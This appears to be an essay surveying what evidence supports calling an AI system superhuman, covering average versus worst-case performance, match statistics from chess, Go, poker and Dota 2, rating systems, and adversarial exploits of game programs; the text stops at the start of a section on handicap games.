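# What evidence should be needed before calling an AI system superhuman

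## What "superhuman" can mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is superhuman at a task when it does that task better than humans do. People use the word for chess and Go programs, systems that predict the shapes of proteins, and language models that outscore professionals on exams. This definition doesn't specify which humans, under what conditions, or whether "better" means better on average or in every case. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, calls "super-human performance" a vague term and lists what it could mean: better than the average person, the average expert, any human, or all of humanity together. In a contest, the conditions matter as much as the choice of humans, because an opponent who has studied a program for months tests it differently from one who has never faced it.

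### The games and the programs

Much of the evidence comes from games, which have clear winners and long records of human play. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture groups by surrounding them. The player whose stones occupy and surround more of the board wins, after White receives fixed compensation for moving second. A chess player wins by checkmate, an attack on the king that no legal move can stop, or when the opponent resigns or runs out of time. Many chess games between strong players are draws. Poker adds hidden information, because players bet on cards their opponents can't see. A player wins the pot by showing the best hand or by betting until everyone else folds. Luck decides single hands, so skill shows only in the average winnings over thousands of them.

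The strongest Go programs combine learning with look-ahead. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network takes in a board position and produces two main outputs, a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Tree search uses both to look ahead from the current position. It follows promising moves, then likely replies, then replies to those, adding one new position at a time and averaging the network's estimates along each branch. The program then tends to play the move it has searched most. The number of positions it examines before a move is called its number of visits, and more visits make its play stronger. The network learns by self-play, in which the program plays millions of games against itself. After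 each game, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the moves the search chose, and its estimates of winning come closer to the actual result.

Outside games, testers usually measure an AI system with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is often the share of correct answers. To compare the system with people, testers also need a human baseline, the results of a stated group of people on the same items.

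### Four claims in one word

The weakest claim is that a system is better than a typical expert, for example that a program reads scans more accurately than the median radiologist. To support that claim, a tester needs to give a representative sample of radiologists the same scans and background information as the program. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets similar rules for testing general mental abilities. A large sample of people gets the same instructions, answer format and access to tools as the system, and the tester then calculates what percentage of them the system outperforms.

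A claim to be better than the best human in ordinary conditions is harder to support with a sample. Burnell and colleagues considered asking a system to match the highest human score, but noted that it is difficult to put an error margin on a maximum. Adding people to a sample can raise its maximum but never lower it, and the best of fifty volunteers may be far below the best of a million. Chess and Go largely avoid this problem because ranking lists identify the top players, whom a developer can invite to a match, but there is no such list for radiologists.

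A program that beats the champion may still lose to a human who has prepared well enough. That person may own a copy of the program, play it every evening for a year, and take advice from other programs. Evidence that no human can beat the program has to come from people who searched hard for a weakness and failed. One repeatable way of winning refutes the claim, while a failed search supports it only as far as the search was thorough. Burden makes the same point against red-teaming, the practice of hiring testers to attack a system, since the system may still have a fault that the testers didn't find.

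A program is perfect if no strategy, human or machine, can do better against it than the rules of the game make unavoidable. Proving this takes a calculation that covers every possible line of play, which is feasible only for fairly small games. Match results cannot prove it. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, and Wang and colleagues assume that any Go program must have weak spots. They wanted to learn how hard those weak spots are to find.

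The four claims do not quite form a single scale from weaker to stronger. A simple program for noughts and crosses is perfect and therefore unbeatable, yet it is no better than a careful ten-year-old, who also draws every game. KataGo with ample search is far stronger than any professional by the usual measures, yet human experts can still beat it consistently with a trick found by a program that Wang and colleagues trained.

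*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, defines "superhuman" as part of a scale that ranks systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Above the beginner's grade, "Emerging", a system is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms 100% of humans. The scale applies to both narrow and general systems. Morris and colleagues rate two narrow systems as Exceptional: Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program to beat a champion. They rate AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as Superhuman.

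They describe these placements as approximate, and their colleagues have not kept to them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, presents Deep Blue as an early example of superhuman performance and counts AlphaGo as superhuman too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also calls AlphaGo superhuman, although Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote both that report and the scale that ranks AlphaGo one level lower. The disagreement arises partly because "outperforms 100% of humans" doesn't specify a test. If the phrase continues the percentile scale, it means better than the best human, and beating the champion in a match is at least a start towards showing that. It could also mean that no human can ever beat the system, and a won match is very little evidence of that.

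### Average case and worst case

Two formulas make the difference exact. Write *s*(π, *o*) for the score that a program π can expect against an opponent *o*, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Write *D*(*o*) for the share of its games in which the program meets that opponent. Average-case performance is the expected score when opponents turn up as *D* describes:

Average(π) = E[*s*(π, *o*)], with *o* drawn from *D*, = Σ *D*(*o*) × *s*(π, *o*)

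The formula multiplies the score against each opponent by how often that opponent appears, then adds up the results. Burden gives the same formula for AI testing in general, with test items in place of opponents. A benchmark score is then only an estimate of the true average, based on the items the benchmark happens to contain.

Worst-case performance is the lowest score against anyone in a set *O* of permitted opponents:

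Worst(π) = min *s*(π, *o*), over all *o* in *O*

This measure ignores how often each opponent appears. An opponent who appears once in a million games counts as much as one who appears every day, so the result depends on which opponents *O* includes. If *O* includes every human with every possible preparation, a good minimum means that no human can beat the program. Showing that the program is perfect requires an *O* that contains every strategy the rules allow. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same idea to tests. It proposes rating a system on each family of abilities, such as reasoning or memory, by its lowest result over all the test batteries for that family.

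A small invented example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Programs P and Q face the same mixture of opponents.

| Opponent | Share of games | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 69.9% | 100% | 95% |
| Professionals | 30.0% | 97% | 95% |
| One player who knows a trick | 0.1% | 0% | 95% |
| **Average case** | | **99%** | **95%** |
| **Worst case** | | **0%** | **95%** |

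P's average is 0.699 × 1 + 0.300 × 0.97 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.990. P is the better program on that measure, but Q is better on the worst case by the full width of the scale. Burden asks whether a Deep Blue that could defeat a world champion but lose to an amateur would be good at chess. P is such a machine, and the answer depends on its use. P is the better choice for a professional who wants a strong practice partner. Q is the better choice for somebody who has to stake money on the program against all comers when anyone can buy and study it. A developer who watches only the average has little reason to repair P, since winning every game against the trick player would raise its average only from 99.0% to 99.1%.

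An ordinary sample of games would probably miss the trick player. If an opponent appears in a share *p* of games, the chance of not meeting them in *n* independent games is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand, the chance of no meeting is about 90% in 100 games and 37% in 1,000. A tester needs about 3,000 games for a 95% chance of at least one encounter. Even then, the encounter is easy to overlook. Over 1,000 games, P would be expected to lose ten, nine of them to professionals, and the tenth loss, to the trick player, looks like the others unless somebody replays the game.

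The rarer a failure is, the more trials it takes to rule out. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that confidence in a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε trials, so a car maker who needs fewer than one crash in 100 million miles would have to drive at least 100 million test miles. They then compared random testing with a deliberate search for failures. In one test, a controller had to keep a simulated human body on its feet from a randomly chosen starting pose. Across five trained controllers, random testing took a median of about 110,000 attempts to produce one fall, while the search took 33. Earlier, weaker versions of each controller had fallen often enough during training for a second network to learn which starting poses were dangerous, and the search tried those poses first. In a driving simulator, the medians were 1,000 attempts with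 random testing and 5 with the search. The method can miss new kinds of weakness because, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, it depends on the finished system failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures.

An average in any contest also depends on which opponents choose to play. The 0.1% in the table applies when only one person knows the trick. If that person publishes it and trick players make up half of P's games, P's average falls to just under 50% without any change to the program. Patients do not choose their illnesses to defeat a diagnostic system, so an average over patients is usually a more reliable guide to next year's performance than an average over opponents, though it can still shift when the system moves to another hospital.

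### A program at stated settings

The same program can play at very different strengths depending on how it is run. Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of a single KataGo network with different amounts of search, using the scale of a website that rates professional Go players. The scale uses Elo ratings, whose differences predict the expected score between two players. With no search, the network rated about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With 8 playouts per move (each playout extends the search by one step), it rated about 3,063, within the world's top 500. With 512, it rated about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human player at the time. These figures are extrapolated through chains of games between programs, and they assume transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The gap at 512 playouts is large enough that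 the network would still rate above the best human even if the estimate were off by a few hundred points. KataGo is therefore superhuman, on average, with 512 playouts per move, but not without search. Splitting a fixed number of visits among more parallel search threads also tends to weaken its play.

The same issue is more complicated for language models, which run with hidden instructions, search engines and other tools, and sometimes call other models. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people will use. They accept the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Performance can also depend on the user. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, since most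 people could not write the prompts that produced its best images.

The human side of the comparison can also vary, particularly in the tools people use. For a self-driving car, Morris and colleagues suggest that the informative comparison may be a driver with modern safety aids, because that is the driver the car would replace. Genewein and colleagues add that "human level" changes as better tools make people more capable. In the extreme case, humans could match any machine by first building one and then using it. They therefore fix a date for the technology. To count as a general superintelligence in their sense, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Claims about Go or chess also need a date, because today's professionals train with the programs, and a match against them is a different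 test from a match against players who never had that chance.

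## Matches against human champions

In May 1997, in New York, Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½, winning two games, losing one and drawing three. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before, but had little else to prepare with because IBM refused his request to see other games the machine had played. The rules let IBM's engineers adjust the program between games, so a weakness Kasparov found in one game might be gone by the next.

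Deep Blue's six games against Kasparov are weak evidence of which player was stronger. A rough 95% confidence interval for Deep Blue's expected score runs from 19% to 98%. The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true value 95% of the time. The match showed that a machine could beat the world champion over six games, but a rematch might well have gone the other way.

### AlphaGo and ELF OpenGo

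AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's top professionals, in Seoul in March 2016. Each side had two hours of thinking time, followed by three one-minute periods, and the winner's prize was $1 million. Lee could study five published games in which an earlier version had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui. AlphaGo won the match 4–1. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that the program's 37th move in the second game astonished commentators. AlphaGo's model of human play estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would choose it.

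Suppose AlphaGo had the same chance *w* of beating Lee in every game. Its chance of winning at least four games out of five would then be 5*w*⁴(1 − *w*) + *w*⁵, which is only about 2.5% when *w* is 28%. If *w* were above 99%, AlphaGo would hardly ever lose a game in a five-game match. The 4–1 score therefore gives a 95% interval of about 28% to 99% for its win rate. If the two players were equally matched, a given side would score 4–1 or better in 6 matches out of 32, or nearly one in five.

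Lee won game four, when he had already lost the match. AlphaGo replied badly to his 78th move, a stone wedged into the centre of the board. Its neural network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% afterwards, and the estimate did not collapse until eight moves later. The organisers had agreed to play all five games whatever the score. If they had stopped once the match was decided, the record would read 3–0, with no sign that the program could misjudge a position so badly. A single loss can't show whether Lee had found a repeatable exploit or a brilliant move that would work only once. He lost game five, and the match ended without settling the question.

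In May 2017 a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0, as Synced's *Facebook Open-Sources Improved Go Bot and Huge Game Library* (2019) notes. Each player had three hours. By then, professionals could study only the moves from dozens of fast games that AlphaGo had won online. DeepMind never published the program's code, so nobody could try out ideas against it at home.

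When a program wins every game, the useful figure is the highest loss rate that remains plausible. If the program loses each game with probability *q*, its chance of winning all *n* games is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and the upper limit on *q* is the value that makes this chance 5%. After three wins in three games, the limit is 63%. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) counts 64 straight wins over champions between 2016 and 2017, which lowers the limit to about 5%, though nearly all were fast online games.

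ELF OpenGo, Facebook's public reimplementation of AlphaZero, had a more demanding test in 2018. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *ELF OpenGo* that it won all 20 games against four professionals ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. Each professional played five games for a fee, with a significant bonus for winning. The program ran on a single graphics processor and took under 50 seconds a move, while the humans had no time limit. Most games lasted three to four hours, and one took more than six.

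By the formula above, a 20–0 record is consistent with a loss rate of up to 14%. It rules out equal strength, since an equal player would win 20 straight games about once in a million attempts. But the calculation assumes that the program was equally likely to lose to each of the four professionals. If one of them had a style the program handled badly, only the five games against that player are relevant, and a 5–0 record is consistent with a loss rate of up to 45%.

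The game records show weaknesses that the score doesn't. Tian and colleagues plotted the program's estimate of its chance of winning after each move and found sudden drops in some games. They attribute these drops to weaknesses such as its handling of ladders, long zigzag chases in which one side keeps threatening to capture a fleeing group. The professionals gained an advantage from these weaknesses but couldn't hold it to the end.

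The 20–0 record also belongs to a prototype. Tian and colleagues could not reproduce it because they had changed the code during training. They then trained a final version, which they measured as about 150 Elo points stronger in games between programs. The claim that the final version is superhuman therefore rests partly on the assumption that strength against programs carries over to humans. Set-up errors can also affect results between programs. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, first reported a 200–0 record against Leela Zero, another public Go program. They then found that they had given Leela Zero less time than intended, and a rerun with equal time ended 198–2.

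### Why poker needs so many hands

The main poker matches used no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. Most were "heads-up", with two players. Each hand starts with two forced bets, the larger of which is called the big blind. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb, so that they can compare games played for different stakes. If the big blind is $100, a player who wins 50 mbb per hand makes an average of $5 a hand, which professionals consider a sizable margin. A heads-up player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 mbb per hand, because the player's forced bet alternates between 1,000 and 500 mbb.

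Luck in a single hand is far larger than any of these margins. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, had a simple poker program play a million hands against itself. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread around their average, was about 13 big blinds per hand, or 13,000 mbb. Averaging over *n* hands divides the spread by √*n*, so a tester who wants to distinguish a true margin *m* from zero with 95% confidence needs about

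*n* = (1.96 × 13,000 / *m*)²

hands. For a very large margin of 150 mbb, that is about 29,000 hands. For a margin of 50 mbb, it is about 260,000.

In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands of poker over seven days against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, and beat it by 91 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. With a standard deviation of 13,000 mbb per hand, the 95% margin of error is about 90 mbb. Burch and colleagues therefore describe the result as only on the edge of statistical significance, even though each professional played for dozens of hours.

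### Taking the luck out

AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, gets more information out of each hand by correcting for luck that the tester can measure. It needs a rough estimate of how much each situation is worth to the program. Whenever a card is dealt, it compares the value of the situation after that card with the average over all the cards that could have come, and adds a correction to the program's result:

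correction = (average estimated value over all possible cards) − (estimated value after the actual card)

Suppose one card in four is estimated to raise the program's expected winnings by 300 chips and the rest to lower them by 100. If the good card comes, AIVAT subtracts 300 from the result, and otherwise it adds 100. The average correction is ¼ × (−300) + ¾ × 100 = 0. It would be zero even if the estimates were poor, because the same estimates appear in both terms and the odds of each card are known. Poor estimates remove less luck, but they don't favour either side.

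AIVAT treats the program's own random choices the same way, since the developers know their probabilities. Good poker requires some randomness, because a player who always bluffs in the same spots becomes predictable. The method also averages over the other private cards the program could have held, because the opponent couldn't see the program's cards and would have acted the same. It cannot correct for the human's random choices, because nobody knows their probabilities.

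In the test with the simple program, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68%, to about 4,000 mbb. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so detecting a margin of 50 mbb takes about 25,000 hands instead of 260,000.

### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

| Program and year | Human opponents | Hands | Program's result (mbb per hand) | 95% margin of error |
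|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 4 | 80,000 | −91 | about ±90 |
| DeepStack, 2016, by chips | 33 | 44,852 | +492 | ±220 |
| DeepStack, 2016, with AIVAT | 33 | 44,852 | +486 | ±40 |
| Libratus, 2017, by chips | 4 | 120,000 | +147 | about ±80 |
| Pluribus, 2019, with AIVAT | 13 | 10,000 | +48 | ±49 |

Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) recruited 33 players from 17 countries through the International Federation of Poker to play against their poker program, DeepStack. They asked each player to complete 3,000 heads-up hands online within four weeks and offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the top three. Only 11 finished, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

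AIVAT can change a player's result substantially, as it did for Martin Sturc, the best of the 11. By chips, Sturc won 515 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 575. After the correction, he was losing 70, give or take 119. A spectator would have seen a professional winning easily, but he was probably losing slightly to the program and had been lucky with the cards.

DeepStack won by a large and precisely measured overall margin, but its opponents were not the world's best. Moravčík and colleagues accepted anyone who registered as a professional, and two-thirds of the entrants dropped out. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), a paper from the developers of the rival program Libratus, calls them "non-elite". The match is good evidence that DeepStack was better than a typical professional, but weaker evidence that it was better than the best.

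Libratus, Claudico's successor at Carnegie Mellon, faced harder opposition. In January 2017, four leading heads-up specialists played 120,000 hands against it over 20 days at a Pittsburgh casino. They divided a $200,000 prize pool according to their results, so each had a reason to keep trying even when far behind. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips. With a big blind of $100, that is 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) reports a statistical significance of 99.98%, which implies a margin of error of roughly 80 mbb.

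The four professionals who played Libratus compared notes in the evenings, but the program also changed during the match. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm describe a component that repaired potential weaknesses the players had found, by working out better replies each night to the bet sizes they had been using. The match therefore tested Libratus together with its nightly repairs. It doesn't show how well a fixed copy would have done if the same players had spent another month on it.

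Brown and Sandholm next built Pluribus, which played six-player poker. In the main experiment, one copy played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five humans at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at the game. Pluribus won 48 mbb per hand after AIVAT, with a margin of error of 49. That result passes a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was winning, but a two-sided 95% interval just includes zero. Carnegie Mellon University reports that in a separate experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, two highly successful tournament players, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and both lost.

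Critics have questioned how much these results show. *SpinGPT* (2025) notes that one top professional finished roughly even with Pluribus. This is weak evidence against the program, because each person played so few hands that chance alone could produce an even result. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) makes the stronger objection that in a large share of six-player hands, all but two players fold in the first round of betting, so the match provides less evidence about pots that several players contest to the end. The claim that Pluribus beat professionals at the usual form of the game still stands, but the objection limits any claim about multiplayer games in general.

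In Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em*, Brown said that Pluribus wins even when its opponents have time to observe and adapt. The 13 professionals shared five seats, so each played about 3,800 hands on average, which is enough to notice habits but too few to measure whether a new tactic earns an extra 50 mbb per hand.

### What thousands of public games revealed

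Matches provide strong opposition because the players are experts, have money and reputation at stake, and can change their approach when something fails. But the players' time is expensive, so the matches are short, and the players rarely get to practise against the exact program they will face. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, is unusual because its developers followed a championship match with four days of play open to the public.

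In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base and try to destroy the other team's. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities. OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself, and on April 13, 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. They played a restricted version of the game, with 17 of its 117 heroes and without some items. Two wins rule out only win rates below about 22%, by the formula for perfect scores.

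In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) tested whether creative opponents could exploit their program, because beating the champions once did not show how it would handle unfamiliar play. They let anyone challenge it online from April 18 to 21, and it won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. The humans abandoned 3,140 of those games, usually when they were losing, but the program's win rate is still 99.0% when all abandoned games are excluded.

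Twenty-nine teams beat the program at least once, but Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team accounted for ten of the 42 losses. That team won its ten games in a row. If every team had had the same 0.6% chance of winning each game, such a streak would have been almost impossible, so this team had found something that worked repeatedly.

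ONE Esports describes the method. The players avoided the large group fights that OpenAI Five excelled at and spread out to attack along separate paths. They also stopped the program's small computer-controlled soldiers from reaching their base, which helped protect their buildings. They used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to damage buildings and escape. Once they had exposed the program's main structure, the program was slow to defend it, and the players destroyed it quickly with items bought for that purpose.

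WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains that OpenAI had switched off the bots' learning for the event, so a tactic that worked once could work again. Players also used forums to share what they learned. The first human win came after 459 games, far more than any championship match would include.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat in *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that affects hand-written game programs. The figures partly support this, since the 115 people who beat OpenAI Five were mostly very highly rated players, and winning therefore seems to have required skill as well as knowledge of the program's habits. But strong players could still beat the program repeatedly. OG had lost to the same program after two games, without the chance to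 keep trying ideas until one worked.

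## Ratings, long public records and handicap games

OpenAI Five's four days of public play produced more than 7,000 games. A rating system condenses a record of that length into one number per player, so that people can compare two players who have never met. The best-known system is the one that the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess. If player A's rating is *d* points above player B's, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

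E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A gap of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 1 / (1 + 1/10), or about 91%, and a gap of 800 gives 1 / (1 + 1/100), or about 99%. Solving the formula for the gap shows that a player who scores a share *s* against an opponent over a long series is 400 × log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*)) points stronger. After each game the system adds *K* × (actual score − expected score) to each player's rating, where *K* is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. With *K* at 10, a favourite who is 400 points ahead gains about 1 point for a win and drops about 9 for a loss.

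Very large gaps in strength are hard to measure from win rates. A program that beats an opponent 99.9% of the time is 400 Elo points stronger than one that beats the same opponent 99% of the time, but the weaker program has a 37% chance of beating that opponent 100 games in a row.

### Chess engines and chess players

Magnus Carlsen led the December 2025 list of the international chess federation, FIDE, with a rating of 2840 (Onmanorama, 2025). His highest career rating was 2882, in May 2014 (ChessStats, *Carlsen, Magnus*). Chess programs, usually called engines, have their own rating lists. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, gives the engine Stockfish 18 a rating of 3612, with a margin of error of 11 points, after 2,800 games on a single processor. The gap between Stockfish and Carlsen appears to be 772 points, and the rating formula would predict that Carlsen would score a little over one point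 per hundred games.

The subtraction isn't valid, because the two numbers come from separate pools of players. Elo's formula uses only differences between ratings, so the overall level of any list is a matter of convention. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would leave predictions for games between engines unchanged, but it would raise Stockfish's apparent lead over Carlsen to 1,272 points. Only games between engines and people could set one list's level relative to the other, and FIDE's ratings include no such games. The margin of 11 points covers luck in Stockfish's games against other engines, but not the unknown difference in level between the lists.

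Even the rating gaps between engines may not carry over to games against humans, because top engines draw with each other so often. Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports 8,829 wins, 16,773 draws and 1,398 losses for the engine in 27,000 games against other engines. Stockfish won about six times as often as it lost, but it scored only 63.8%, which corresponds to a lead of about 98 points over its average opponent. If engines improved until they drew every game with each other, their ratings would converge, no matter how heavily they beat grandmasters. Time limits also differ, since Schüle's list uses games with ten minutes per side plus five seconds a move, while games for FIDE's main list can last for hours.

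Stockfish is surely stronger than Carlsen, but these figures can't show by how much. The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' rating estimates for KataGo.

### What a single number leaves out

Elo assumes that advantages are transitive and that their odds multiply. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, the formula predicts that A will beat C by 9 to 1. Real results can differ from this prediction, and in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, C usually beats A.

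Suppose A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90% and C beats A in 90%. If everyone plays everyone equally often, all three score 50% and receive the same Elo rating, which wrongly predicts an even game in each pairing. If an exact copy of B then joins the pool, A gets a second easy opponent and its average rises to 63%, while C gets a second hard one and falls to 37%. The ratings that best fit these results put A about 144 points above C, so the formula predicts that A will score about 70% against C, when it actually scores 10%.

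David Balduzzi and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, analysed this weakness. They split a table of results into a part that ratings can explain and a cyclic remainder, which averages out to zero for each player. Their extended version of Elo gives each player two extra numbers, *a* and *b*, as well as a rating *r*. The log-odds that player *i* beats player *j* are then

*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ + (*a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ*a*ⱼ)

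The term in brackets can represent a simple cycle, and it changes sign when the players swap places, as it should. They also proposed an average that doesn't change anybody's result when extra copies of a player are added. It weights opponents by their share in an equilibrium mixture, a way of choosing among the players at random that no single player can beat on average.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi et al., 2019) examines how cycles affect training. In a purely transitive game, a program that learns to beat its latest version also gets better against everyone else. In a purely cyclic game, it can keep beating its latest version forever without making overall progress, like a player who moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Most real games mix the two, so a program's steady gains against its own earlier versions don't guarantee steady gains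 against other opponents.

How much this matters for the strongest programs depends on whether cycles persist at high levels of skill. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles shrink at those levels. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, whose height is skill and whose width is the variety of strategies that can beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where there are few ways to play as badly as possible, wide in the middle, where many styles work against some opponents and fail against others, and narrow again towards perfect play. To test the idea, they sampled strategies in several games, including Go on very small boards, largely by running search programs at different strengths.

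If this picture is right and the best current programs are close to perfect play, a single rating should describe them well. The program that Wang and colleagues trained to beat KataGo is a hard test of this. It wins 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo plays at a strength above any human's, so a rating calculated from those games alone would put it about 600 points above KataGo. It also wins 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, which it never trained against. ELF OpenGo is probably stronger than the top human on a rating list of Go professionals, who was rated 3,828 at the time. Someone who scored 3.5% against that player would have a rating of about 3,250, enough for the world's top 250. Yet novices beat the program Wang and colleagues trained, and one of its developers, a weak amateur, has beaten it too.

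No single rating fits these results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats ordinary amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. In the formal version of the spinning top, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so a cycle like this must fit inside one layer, and KataGo would share that layer with weak amateurs. This doesn't refute Czarnecki and colleagues, since full-board Go may leave a great deal of room above KataGo, and the top may narrow only there. But it shows that a program can play better than every human without reaching the narrow part. Czarnecki and colleagues also drew their samples from programs built to play well in general, whereas Wang and colleagues trained theirs to beat one fixed opponent. Cycles can be rare among the players in a rating pool and still be easy to produce on purpose.

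### Two months at the top of a public ladder

A program can also be rated in the same pool as its human rivals, which puts them all on one scale. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) use this kind of evidence in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. In Generals.io, two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each sees only the squares next to their own territory, and both move every half second. The program learned by self-play for seven days on four graphics processors. Its developers then entered one fixed version on the game's public ladder, a ranking in which the site chooses the opponents, from April 8 to June 8, 2026.

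The program was first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period. Straka and colleagues point out that these are one continuous record and shouldn't count as ten separate tests. Because the site's ratings depend on a hidden measure of uncertainty, they collected every ranked game from the two months, 173,776 games among 14,616 players, and recalculated the ratings, starting every player at the same rating. They merged accounts when the owner confirmed that the accounts belonged to one person. The program came first under both rating systems they tried, at all three settings of each.

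The certainty of the program's lead depends on the setting *K*. To estimate it for Elo, Straka and colleagues recalculated every rating 20,000 times, each time using the games from 62 days drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from the 62 days of play. A rating mostly reflects a player's last 400/*K* games, which is about 40 games with *K* at 10 and ten with *K* at 40. Another player matched or overtook the program in only 0.3% of the recalculations with *K* at 10, but in 6% at 20 and 25% at 40, because a good run can briefly put someone on top when ratings reflect so few games. The result with *K* at 10 deserves the most weight for a claim about lasting strength, and FIDE uses that value for its strongest players. But Straka and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the period and the analysis afterwards.

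The other rating system, OpenSkill, estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. Among players with at least 100 games, it gave the program a 97.7% to 99.3% chance of being the strongest. When Straka and colleagues let uncertainty grow while a player was inactive, which resembles a rule on the site, the chance fell to between 65% and 72%, though the program still came first. The drop reflects uncertainty about the current skill of strong players who have stopped playing.

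The direct results avoid most of these modelling choices. The program won 946 of its 1,147 ranked games in the two months. Straka and colleagues followed its games against the two strongest humans until September 20. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, 189–67, and shimatetsu 32–18. By the Elo formula, those scores correspond to leads of about 180 and 100 points. With 95% confidence, the program's win rate against Mithraaaa is at least 68%. The lower limit for the shorter series against shimatetsu is only 51%.

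Straka and colleagues specify which results they mean by "superhuman": the weekly standings, the recalculated ratings and the wins against the two top players. Their claim is easy to check, and it is a strong one about average-case performance on this ladder at this pace. The pace probably helps the program, which needs about 32 milliseconds to choose a move on a laptop.

They did not measure exploitability, the most that an ideal opponent could win from the program, and they report no attempt to train an adversary against the finished version. They do give a reason to expect some robustness. The version they entered averages the network's settings over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, so it may keep skills against opponents that the latest version no longer faces. In their experiments, this averaging made the program stronger against other versions of itself, but those experiments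 did not include an opponent looking for weaknesses.

The ladder provided a partial test of that kind, because the program never changed and its opponents could watch recordings of its games. One opponent, Mithraaaa, played it 256 times. No opponent who played it at least ten times during the two months had a winning record against it, and the program won 12 of the 15 later games against the two top players. An easy trick for beating it would probably have shown up in those results, but one that only another trained program could discover might not have. Straka and colleagues have released their training code and a simulator that plays over 40 million turns a second, so a deliberate search for such a trick should take fairly little compute.

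### Shin Jin-seo and KataGo

When a program wins almost every even game, handicap games measure its lead better. The weaker side gets a head start, and the head start at which the two sides score equally measures the gap between them. This method needs no rating pool and can distinguish a program that wins 99% of even games from one that wins 99.9%. In Go, the weaker player takes Black and places extra stones on the board before White's first move.

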